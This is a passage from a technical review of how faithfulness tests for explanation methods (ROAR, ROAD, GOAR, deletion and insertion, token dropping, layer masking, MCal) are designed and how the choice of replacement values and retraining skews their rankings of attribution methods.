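| Top pixels removed first and last, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
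| With and without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, top pixels last | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of methods, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), runs the filled images through the original model. ROAD took 33 seconds to score one explanation method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

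ROAD therefore tests the original model and avoids the extra computation of retraining. However, the evidence for it is mostly that different versions of the test agree, and they can share an error. Cai and colleagues object that a test may be unfair to integrated gradients if it fills pixels with something other than the method's reference image. ROAD's fill also assumes that nearby pixels have similar values. This is a good assumption for single pixels scattered over a small image, but pixels in the middle of a missing 16-by-16 patch have no intact neighbours.

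### Shifting images instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One explanation gives these pixels scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Accuracy after retraining falls only when both pixels are removed, so ROAR can't distinguish the two explanations, although the first matches the real differences better.

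GOAR subtracts a multiple of the explanation from the image, so pixels with high scores change more than pixels with low scores. The subtraction can leave a pattern from which a new network could recognise the class, much as it could from a visible mask. To remove this pattern, Park and colleagues add some noise and clean the image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise. They then retrain the classifier and count every image it has misclassified at any strength of subtraction so far. The count is cumulative because a strong subtraction can carry an image past the other class and make it recognisable again.

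A test of GOAR used artificial examples made of 64 numbers, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A single number is enough for about 97 percent accuracy. ROAR, and ROAD with retraining added, gave the same result for a correct explanation as for heavily corrupted ones, while GOAR distinguished them. Because these inputs are extremely redundant, the test shows that ROAR can fail completely but not how often it does.

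Park and colleagues also used three tabular datasets with logistic regression, whose coefficients can serve as the correct explanation. GOAR's scores rose with the overlap between an explanation's top features and the largest coefficients (correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66), while ROAR's fell (−0.75, −0.63 and −0.87). The test's setup probably explains part of GOAR's success, because shifting an example along the coefficients is the most direct way to change a logistic regression model's output.

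The researchers concede that deleting pixels is acceptable for ranking individual pixels, which is the aim of a top-K ablation test. GOAR is better suited to explanations that describe a direction in which to change an image. It also needs a diffusion model for the data, and its scores still come from a retrained network.

### One model trained on random masks

Jain and colleagues retrained each of their models only once, on images with half the patches removed at random. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens for ViT-S. ROAR's masks follow the explanation under test, although Jain and colleagues describe them as random too. This difference matters for mask leakage because random masks have no connection with the class, so a network can't learn to predict the class from them. The same retrained model can also be used to test every explanation, after about 20 hours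 of training on four graphics processors. Park and colleagues describe a similar approach called Eval-X, which masks each pixel with a probability of one half during training.

Retraining made ResNet-50's predictions much more stable when parts of the input were removed, and its four rankings no longer tied in the top-K ablation test. Retraining changed ViT-S's behavior little, so Jain and colleagues conclude that evaluators can test the original transformer.

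The ResNet-50 result does not show what caused the original tie. Jain and colleagues computed new LIME explanations from the retrained network, so both the explanations and the tested model had changed. Retraining may have reduced explanation-time bias, evaluation-time bias or both. Scoring the original network's explanations on the retrained network would help to separate these possibilities. The result also does not make the original network's explanations more trustworthy. Jain and colleagues stress that findings about a retrained substitute may not hold for the model someone wanted to explain.

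Hooker and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the new network has the same design, and that if accuracy drops well below the random control, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. That inference is risky because a program that outlined the main object without using the model would also lower accuracy. The two best-performing methods in ROAR, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, do seem to remove whole objects.

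### Changing the model less

Cai and colleagues propose retraining only the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into class scores, on masked images and freezing the other layers. With 90 percent of ImageNet pixels removed at random, their ResNet-50 reached 13.0 percent accuracy, compared with 63.5 percent in ROAR and 0.5 percent with no retraining. The comparison is rough because they used a tenth of the training images, but it suggests that much of the accuracy in ROAR comes from features that the new network learned and the original didn't have.

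In this version, integrated gradients beat random on ResNet-50. Keeping its top tenth of pixels gave 24.7 percent accuracy, against 13.0 percent for random pixels. On a transformer, the figures barely differed, at 9.9 and 8.0 percent. Cai and colleagues attribute this to integrated gradients rather than to the test. They also treat the method's wins elsewhere as a sign that the test works, because theory had led them to expect those wins. This makes the wins weaker evidence for the test. Mask leakage may also have contributed, since even a single layer can learn from the positions of the kept pixels.

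In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune one copy of the model by briefly continuing its training on images with up to 10 percent of the pixels removed at random. The explanations still come from the original model, and the copy is used only to score them. To keep the test images similar to the training images, the researchers remove a random half of the top-ranked pixels, never more than 10 percent of the image, and average the results over 50 such draws.

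Fine-tuning protected well against missing pixels. On the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100, removing 10 percent of the pixels at random cut a small ResNet's accuracy from 73.2 to 41.8 percent. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.1 percent on intact images and 73.0 percent with pixels missing.

To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues took one explanation and made worse versions of it by mixing in more and more noise. A sound test should put the versions in order, from least to most noise. The table gives the rank correlation with the correct order when top-ranked pixels go first, with signs set so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards:

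| Explanation and images | Plain removal | ROAR | Random draws only | Random draws and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Mask leakage could explain this, because noise hides the information that the original mask's shape reveals. Zheng and colleagues' method did best overall, but most of the improvement came from removing a few pixels at random. Fine-tuning made a difference in only one of the four rows. The check also assumes that the original explanation was good. It shows whether a test can detect noise, which may be easier than choosing between two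 serious methods.

The fine-tuned copy is still a different model from the original, though it is closer than ROAR's. A small vision transformer's accuracy on intact images fell from 50.3 to 46.9 percent after fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues also found that removing more pixels during fine-tuning made the copy more robust but lowered its agreement with the original model's predictions. An evaluator who wants to remove large parts of an image therefore has to use a copy that resembles the original less.

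## How the choice of replacement value changes the ranking

An evaluator who tests the original model instead of a retrained copy still has to choose a replacement value. In the earlier examples, the tests went wrong because networks behave strangely on unfamiliar images. But the replacement value can determine which explanation ranks highest even when the model doesn't behave this way.

Take the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ and an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, so the output is 8. Replacing a feature's value x with r lowers the output by the feature's weight times (x − r). Suppose the dataset averages are 0 for the first feature and 4 for the second:

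| Replacement value | Drop from removing feature 1 | Drop from removing feature 2 | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 · (1 − 0) = 3 | 1 · (5 − 0) = 5 | Feature 2 |
| Dataset mean | 3 · (1 − 0) = 3 | 1 · (5 − 4) = 1 | Feature 1 |

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing with zero measures how much the feature's whole value adds to the output. Replacing with the mean measures how much the output depends on the feature being higher or lower than usual, which is probably what a doctor would want to know about a patient with a high risk score. Unfamiliar inputs don't cause the disagreement, because a linear model applies the same weights whatever the input values are.

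*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) extends this point to linear models with any number of features. It proves that if a deletion test sets features to zero, explanations that rank features by weight times value get the best possible score. For a linear model, the common methods gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which covers one part of the input at a time) all rank features this way. In the example, all four put feature 2 first.

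Their second proposition concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. This changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, whatever the feature's value. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best explanations rank features by weight alone, as plain gradients and SmoothGrad do. That ranking would put feature 1 first. Their proof seems to have a sign error, because this noise raises the output when the weight is positive, and success in a deletion test means a fall in the output. In the example, adding noise to feature 1 raises the output from 8 to 9.5 on average. The proposition would hold if the test subtracted the noise. The features' values would still not matter, so the best explanations under this test would differ from the best ones under a test that uses zeros.

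### Deletion and insertion on real networks

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 replacement values included zero, several average colours, a random colour, two kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement value, and it changed just as much on a vision transformer.

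The choice of replacement value can change which method ranks first. Blücher and colleagues compared three methods by removing the most important regions first. Integrated gradients ranked first when they filled the regions with pieces of random training photographs, but last when they used a diffusion model.

The choice of replacement changed the ranking less in the breast MRI experiment by Poolpol and colleagues. Grad-CAM and a method based on the transformer's attention were the best two of six methods whether removed inputs were replaced with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or hidden by attention masking. The order of these two changed, but their confidence intervals overlapped every time.

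Insertion rankings looked much more stable on the ResNet-50 that Picard and colleagues tested. To find out why, they measured how far each altered image was from the training distribution by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for its nearest training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

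This is partly because most of the area under a deletion curve builds up early, while the photograph is nearly intact and the class score is still high. Insertion starts from filler alone, which is unfamiliar to the network, so explanations score higher if they quickly make the input more familiar. Different fills may produce similar rankings for this reason, so the stable ranking is weak evidence that insertion measures faithfulness. A top-K ablation test with a small K resembles the start of deletion. It avoids the images with the most pixels replaced, but its result still depends on the replacement value.

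### Removing information without creating strange images

Picard and colleagues argue that a replacement value should remove the information in a region without pushing the image far from the training distribution. They measured removal by how much the logits shrank as the replacement value covered more of the image. Among the existing replacement values, those that removed more information also pushed images further from the training distribution.

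Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 eight images made only of filler, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them, even though such images should give a model no reason to prefer any class. A patch that looks empty to a person can therefore still push a network toward a class.

They therefore made a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser looks for an image x that minimises

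‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of features in the network's second-to-last layer. If all of these features are zero, the last layer outputs only its bias terms, which are the same for every image. To keep the result similar to a natural image, the researchers fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the training data, and the optimiser changes only how the frequencies line up. The replacement images looked very different for different networks. They offered a better compromise between removing information and staying in distribution than the existing fills did.

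Optimising a replacement image to produce small features doesn't guarantee a neutral fill. The bias terms may still favour some classes over others. The optimisation also uses the whole replacement image, but the test pastes pieces of it into a photograph, where the network combines them with the surrounding pixels. A better compromise between these two measures doesn't show that the resulting ranking of explanations is more accurate.

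### Combining both orders of removal

Blücher and colleagues kept the existing replacement values and changed the score. Their 40 versions of the test produced 17 different rankings of explanation methods when the most important regions were replaced first, and 23 when the least important were replaced first.

Let M be the average probability of the original class when the most important regions go first, L the average when the least important go first, and R the average under random removal. An explanation can beat random by R − M in the first test, which is at most R, and by L − R in the second, which is at most 1 − R. A harsh fill lowers R and leaves little room for improvement in the first test, while a gentle fill leaves little room in the second. Adding the two improvements gives the symmetric relevance gain:

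(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

Suppose a harsh fill gives R = 0.2, M = 0.1 and L = 0.5, and a gentle one gives R = 0.6, M = 0.3 and L = 0.7. The improvement R − M is 0.1 with the harsh fill and 0.3 with the gentle one, while the improvement L − R is 0.3 with the harsh fill and 0.1 with the gentle one. The symmetric gain, L − M, is 0.4 in both cases.

With this score, the 40 versions produced seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The score for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had a variance of 0.0005 between versions, compared with 0.011 or more for the one-sided scores.

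Picard and colleagues calculated the symmetric gain for 12 methods and 10 replacement values and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues got stable results because they tested no replacement values that remove a lot of information. The two experiments are hard to compare, because Picard and colleagues don't count the distinct rankings, and 12 methods can be ranked in many more ways than Blücher and colleagues' six.

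The linear example supports the objection in principle. With zero as the replacement value, removing feature 2 first leaves an output of 3, and removing feature 1 first leaves 5. An explanation that ranks feature 2 first therefore has a symmetric gain of 5 − 3 = 2. With the mean as the replacement value, the outputs are 7 and 5, and the same explanation has a gain of 5 − 7 = −2. Although the symmetric gain cancels the random curve, the replacement value still affects which feature matters more.

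The researchers also disagree about what makes a fill good. Blücher and colleagues consider a fill more reliable if the model still recognises the photograph after random regions are replaced. For Picard and colleagues, this could mean that the fill has failed to remove information. One result gives Blücher and colleagues some support. On a vision transformer, filling random regions with a diffusion model lowered the class probability about as much as dropping the tokens, which puts nothing in their place, so the diffusion model probably didn't restore much evidence of the class. It might restore more when an explanation selects a whole object or the whole background.

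### Filling regions with an image generator

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf mask the patches that an explanation ranks highest, from 10 to 50 percent of the photograph, and have Stable Diffusion fill them in with the model's second-choice class. In a picture of an electric guitar, for example, it would try to paint an acoustic guitar over those patches. The explanation gets credit only if the model then predicts the second-choice class, so a change to some other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count.

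The credit also depends on where the evidence for the new class lies. The researchers compute a new explanation for the repainted image and measure what share of the explanation's top pixels fall in the repainted area or in places that already supported the second-choice class.

To compare their test with simpler ones, they rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the average real explanation and a random ranking:

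| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet (cats and dogs) | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The new test had the widest gap on all three convolutional networks, but blur did slightly better on the transformer. The rescaling hides how large the original differences were. The formula also ignores the sign of the gap, so it would give a high score to a test in which random rankings beat real explanations. Even when real explanations win, a wide gap doesn't show that the test ranks them in the right order.

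On the convolutional networks, the simpler tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while the Stable Diffusion test put Grad-CAM or FullGrad (another gradient-based method) first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad does well on the simpler tests because its maps are scattered, so removing the top pixels produces strange images. Their own test may instead favor compact maps. Stable Diffusion fills isolated pixels poorly, which is why they use whole patches, and it may also paint a convincing object more easily in one compact area than in scattered patches. In a study with 22 participants, people strongly preferred the explanations that the Stable Diffusion test ranked first, but this is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

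The generator can also add evidence. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50 percent because, beyond that, Stable Diffusion often adds a second object. It could also do this with smaller areas, and the check on where the evidence lies wouldn't detect it, because the new object would be inside the repainted area. The test also works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw well enough for the classifier to recognise. For ResNet-50, this was 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

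Even without a prompt, a generator fills the missing region with some content, and Blücher and colleagues note that this can push the prediction towards whatever class the content resembles. Averaging over several generated fills may help, but each one adds computation.

Picard and colleagues raise a more basic problem, using the example of a classifier that relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies. A correct explanation ranks the snow highest. If the test removes the snow and a generator fills the gap based on the surroundings, the generator will probably produce more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Removing the animal could even add snow and strengthen the evidence. In another of their examples, a random mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstructed image, so the two explanations would get similar deletion scores. They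 therefore want a fill that doesn't depend on the image, a condition that ROAD's averages of neighbouring pixels don't meet either.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, had already objected that a plausible picture isn't necessarily in distribution, and that a generator replaces features instead of removing them. They keep the simple fills but give less weight to strange images. Each masked image gets a score based on how closely its features in a network match those of a known class. The score is 0 if the match is as poor as a fully grey image's, and 1 if it is as close as the original's. They multiply the predicted probability by this score, so a prediction of 0.8 with a score of 0.25 counts as 0.2. However, the score may fall either because the image is strange or because the object is gone.

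Generated fills may make more sense when a feature's absence has a natural meaning. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to fill covered regions in microscope images of tissue. If a generator replaced a tumour with healthy tissue, the test would measure how the model being explained responds to the same sample without the tumour, which is medically meaningful. The result would still depend on the generator painting healthy tissue correctly.

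### Choosing settings that favour a method

No replacement value is clearly right, so an evaluator can try several and report the one that favours a particular method. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could promote any method this way.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how little it takes. They scored three methods on handwritten digits, with lower scores being better:

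| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the replacement value from noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first. Both are common in published work, so a reader who saw only one set of results would have no reason to doubt the ranking.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of settings, varying the replacement value, the number of pixels removed at each step and whether to normalise the attribution scores. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first, although Kernel SHAP won only narrowly, by 19.55 to 19.95. The ranking was harder to manipulate on ImageNet, where plain gradients stayed in first place whichever method they tried to favour.

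An evaluator can also favour a method by accident. LIME's rankings depend on the colour it uses to hide regions, so LIME may do better in a test that uses the same colour. Blücher and colleagues checked for this effect in eight comparisons using Shapley values. Explanations computed with the same fill as the test came first in six and were very close behind in the other two. Integrated gradients with a black reference image could similarly benefit from a test that uses black. Kavak and Wachinger point out that this method gives dark pixels no credit, even important ones, because they match the reference. A test that uses black wouldn't penalise this, because blacking out a dark pixel hardly changes it.

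Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to improve a method's rank by choosing one convenient setting. But someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and a list with many kinds of noise would favour methods that do well with noise. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the settings share.

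### Explanations trained on the test

Some recent methods learn to produce explanations that score well on deletion and insertion. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to produce explanations that lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score. An ordinary ranking changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient for training. The researchers therefore use a soft ranking, in which a region can be, say, 70 percent inside the top K.

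On a ViT-B/16, this network got a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611. Adjusting it for three more steps on each test image improved these to 0.121 and 0.649, better than the strongest competing method's 0.142 and 0.638. But those steps optimise nearly the same quantities that the evaluation measures, so the improvement isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

A network trained this way could learn to exploit the test. For example, if scattered black squares make a classifier predict "maze", an explainer trained only on deletion could lower its score by choosing scattered squares, regardless of what they cover. Training on insertion as well should help, because the top regions must then also support the original prediction on their own.

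Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on individual pixels could exploit fine patterns that the classifier is vulnerable to. They rank larger regions instead, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks in the explanation. They also average their test results over black, grey and blurred fills. These precautions make such patterns harder to exploit, but they acknowledge that the scores are only proxies for the quality of an explanation and depend on the replacement image.

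*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* trains another explainer, Ra-NEM, on the same kind of score. The paper argues that this is principled if one accepts that the area under the curves measures faithfulness well. It also shows that a single ranking can be optimal at every K if the best set of K features is always contained in the best set of K + 1.

The best set of regions for one K may not contain the best set for a smaller K. Suppose region A alone gives a class probability of 0.5, B and C each give 0.1 alone but 0.9 together, and A with either of them gives 0.6. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so even a perfectly trained explainer can't produce a ranking that is best for both K = 1 and K = 2.

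Ra-NEM also passes a standard check in which researchers randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes. Passing is evidence that its explanations depend on the model, but an explanation that exploited the model's particular weaknesses would probably pass too.

A method trained on the test may score well for another reason. Kavak and Wachinger criticise DiffIG, which guides integrated gradients with a predictor of its own test score. In its developers' experiments, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 percent of its best score without this guidance, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many paths.

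It is better to evaluate a trained explainer with tests that were not used to train it. Schinagl and colleagues also used ROAD and compared their explanations with the outlines of objects, and they report that their method kept its advantage. But ROAD still removes pixels in ranked order, so it may share some weaknesses with deletion. Agreement with object outlines measures plausibility.

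## Dropping tokens, masking inside the network and correcting the outputs

An evaluator who removes a region without replacing it doesn't have to choose a replacement value. Vision transformers can do this by dropping tokens, and Balasubramanian and Feizi adapted the idea to convolutional networks. Sridhar and colleagues keep the black patches and correct the model's outputs afterwards. All three methods leave the original weights unchanged, so they avoid the main drawback of retraining.

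### Dropping tokens

Jain and colleagues drop the unwanted tokens just before the first self-attention layer, when every token already includes a code for its patch's position. The remaining tokens keep their codes, so if patches 2 and 3 are dropped, patch 4 still has the code for position 4. Renumbering the tokens would give the model the wrong positions for some patches, perhaps placing the dog's tail next to its ears.

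Self-attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weight of token j is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ measures how relevant token j is to the one the layer is updating. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dropping the third removes its term from the sum, so the other two get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Blacking out the third patch leaves a token in the sum. It still gets some weight, so information about a black square mixes into the other tokens.

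Jain and colleagues compared dropping tokens with blacking out pixels on ViT-S. Dropping tokens changed fewer predictions, kept the changed ones closer in meaning to the originals, and spread predictions more evenly across classes. But ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 even with black pixels, so a good part of its advantage came from its architecture or training.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) argues that an image with a dropped token stays within the model's natural input space. This is plausible for the paper's method, which drops one token at a time and leaves the other 195. LIME drops about 98 at once, and a model that always had 196 tokens in training may not handle that equally well. The best evidence that ViT-S does so on ImageNet is that training it with half the tokens missing barely changed its behaviour.

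The position codes of the remaining tokens also show where the gaps are. Ordinary training would not normally teach a transformer to use these gaps, but a transformer retrained on images with tokens selected by an explanation could learn to recognise classes from the gaps' positions, as with mask leakage.

### Token dropping in recent work

Kang and colleagues scored each token by how much the probability of the correct class fell when they dropped it. They compared the resulting ranking with Grad-CAM's by removing the top tokens from each. On a standard ViT-B/16, removing one token lowered the probability by an average of 0.06 with their ranking and 0.02 with Grad-CAM's. Removing 20 tokens lowered it by 0.20 with their ranking and 0.11 with Grad-CAM's.

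The result for one token is almost guaranteed, because Kang and colleagues' method gives the top rank to whichever token lowers the probability most when dropped alone. The result for 20 tokens is better evidence, though they don't include a random ranking for comparison. Dropping one token at a time also misses duplicated evidence. In a photograph of two Labradors, every token could get a low score because dropping any one of them leaves at least one dog intact.

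They also used token dropping to decide whether a prediction relied mainly on features outside the object, then repeated the check by adding noise to the object or its background. For the standard model, the two checks agreed on only 60 to 63 percent of 4,375 images, depending on how they summarised the token scores, compared with the 50 percent expected if both results were coin flips. The checks may disagree because one removes tokens and the other adds noise, or because the first tests tokens one by one and the second tests whole areas.

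Researchers now also use attention masking on models that answer questions about images. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask image and question tokens to estimate each token's Shapley value. They combine these values into a score for how strongly the text pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image, such as "yellow" for a banana shown in another colour. Across nine models, accuracy was 96 percent in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores and 15 percent in the tenth with the highest.

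This suggests the score measures something real, but it is weak evidence that the individual token values are accurate. By construction, the values have a sum that depends on how far the model's full answer is from its text-only answer. On questions where the text suggests the wrong answer, that distance alone should predict many of the errors.

### Where token dropping doesn't fit

The regions an evaluator wants to remove may not line up with the fixed boundaries of tokens. Jain and colleagues drop every token that a removed region touches. A square of 28 by 28 pixels that starts 28 pixels from the top and left edges touches nine tokens, so 48 by 48 pixels are removed, almost three times the square's area. The excess is smaller when neighbouring squares are also removed. Removing these extra pixels put ViT-S at a disadvantage in their comparisons, so it can't explain why ViT-S did better.

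Token dropping also doesn't suit methods that need partial removal, such as learned masks and integrated gradients. Multiplying exp(sⱼ) by a number between 0 and 1 would make a token partly present, but this would again give the model something that didn't occur in its training.

The most serious limit of token dropping is that it requires a transformer. It can't be used to test explanations of a ResNet-50, and running this cleaner test on a transformer instead is little help in explaining the ResNet-50.

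### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking still puts numbers in the hidden cells, because a convolutional network requires them, but it is designed to keep them from affecting the result. It passes a second grid through the network along with the image, with 1 for visible cells and 0 for hidden ones. At each convolution or pooling layer, it works as follows.

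1. Set all hidden cells to zero.
2. Fill the hidden cells next to the visible area with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat this outwards until the filled border is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Mark an output cell as visible if its filter covered at least one visible cell, and as hidden otherwise.

Step 4 keeps the outputs at the edge of the mask because discarding them would shrink the visible area at every layer. A visible square 16 cells wide would lose one cell on each side with each 3-by-3 filter and disappear after eight layers. But these edge outputs depend partly on hidden cells, and a sudden drop to zero there can activate filters that detect edges. The border in step 2 prevents this drop. If the visible neighbours of a hidden cell have the values 90, 100 and 110, the cell gets their average, 100.

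Near the end of the network, a layer averages each feature over the whole grid. Layer masking divides this average by the share of cells that are visible, because the zeros in the hidden cells would otherwise weaken the features of a half-hidden image. If nothing is hidden, these steps change nothing, and the network gives its original output.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly after losing up to half of its patches at random. This table gives its accuracy averaged over the whole course of removal, using square patches:

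| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |

With layer masking, unlike with black or grey patches, removing patches at random does less damage than removing the most salient ones first, as one would expect from the loss of evidence. This is good evidence that layer masking removes most of the effect of scattered masks, which matters for a test that uses random rankings as its control.

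Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested the method with parts removed. Averaged over several orders and ways of dividing the image, accuracy was 0.440 with grey, 0.450 with layer masking but without the smoothly filled border, and 0.560 with the full method. Almost all the improvement over grey depends on that border. Masking only the first two groups of layers gave 0.510.

### Mask shapes and LIME

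Mask leakage can affect an ordinary network too, for example if a black patch is shaped like sunglasses. To test for this, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the labelled object exactly, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. Layer masking gave the lowest accuracy with the object covered and the highest with the rearranged mask. They take this as a sign that layer masking leaks the least information through the mask's shape.

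The low accuracy with the object covered supports this. The high accuracy with the rearranged mask is less informative, because much of the object is visible and any method that disturbs the network less should do well. Layer masking also isn't always best. For a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches, black or grey fill gave average accuracy about as high as layer masking did, or higher.

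Layer masking inside LIME greatly improved its explanations of ResNet-50 in the top-20 test described earlier. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, LIME with black or grey patches marked parts of the cat as evidence for "Bernese mountain dog". The explanation with layer masking looked more sensible, though that is only evidence of plausibility.

The test itself still filled the removed regions with grey. Running it with layer masking as well would give a less biased test of an unmodified ResNet-50. Adding a random ranking would show directly whether LIME beats chance on that network. But layer masking requires rewriting every layer, so someone who can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs can't use it.

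### Correcting the outputs with MCal

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, needs only the model's logits. It multiplies the list of logits z by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b:

R(z) = Wz + b

To choose W and b, the researchers run the model f on many clean inputs x and on masked copies x′. They then minimise the average of

−log( the probability that R(f(x′)) assigns to the class f predicts for x )

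The correction learns to give a masked input the prediction the model made for the clean one, so it requires no correct labels. Suppose masking lowers a model's "tumour" logit by 2, so that a masked scan with a visible tumour scores 3 for "healthy" and 2 for "tumour". Adding 2 to the "tumour" logit raises it to 4 and restores the prediction "tumour". A masked healthy scan with scores of 5 and 1 would get 5 and 3 and stay "healthy".

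The loss MCal minimises is convex in W and b because it is convex in the corrected logits, which are linear in W and b. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Many settings of b are equally good, because adding the same constant to every corrected logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Sridhar and colleagues' claim that training always arrives at the same solution is too strong. Reaching the lowest loss also doesn't guarantee the lowest missingness bias, which they measure separately with the KL divergence.

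They recommend a separate correction for each removal rate, because the size of the bias depends on the share of features removed. For images they fitted one at every sixteenth from 0 to 15/16, and for text and tables one at every tenth up to 9/10. Each input gets the correction fitted at the rate nearest its own. This is a small problem for top-K ablation, because the test would switch corrections as K increases, and a prediction could flip because of the switch rather than the removal of the latest region.

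### Results by dataset

The table repeats the KL divergences given earlier and adds the results for retraining and MCal (lower is better). "Built-in" means the model's own way of leaving features out.

| Dataset | Original | Retrained | Built-in | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
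| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet | 0.117 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 0.106 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal did best on seven of the eight datasets, though retraining nearly matched it on PhysioNet. On the eighth, the brain scans, retraining did better by a factor of about ten. The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because it used a different correction for each removal rate while a single retrained model had to handle them all. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal with only one correction usually did worse than retraining.

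Even so, fitting an MCal correction took five seconds or less once the researchers had the logits. On three datasets where they plotted accuracy, the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate at every removal rate.

XGBoost's handling of missing values may explain why built-in support made the skew worse on two of the three tables. When a record lacks a value, its decision trees send the record down a default branch at each split on that feature. If no training record had a gap there, the default wasn't learned from data, so a record with many gaps may follow a series of arbitrary branches. Filling the gaps with column averages at least gives the trees values they were trained to handle.

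### Is the bias superficial?

From these results, Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the model's outputs rather than a deep flaw in its internal features. The results support this for their medical models. If masking had destroyed the information about the class, no correction of the logits could bring it back. MCal could at best give every input the same class, and the divergence would be high rather than near zero.

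There is good reason to doubt that it holds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the case that first exposed the problem. The network's last layer is a matrix and a list of constants, so applying MCal amounts to replacing that layer with another of the same kind. Retraining the last layer can therefore do everything MCal can, and more. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, retraining the last layer recovered far less accuracy than retraining the whole network did in ROAR, which suggests that much of the damage happens before the outputs. That comparison was rough and involved removing 90 percent of the pixels, so it doesn't settle the matter for milder masking.

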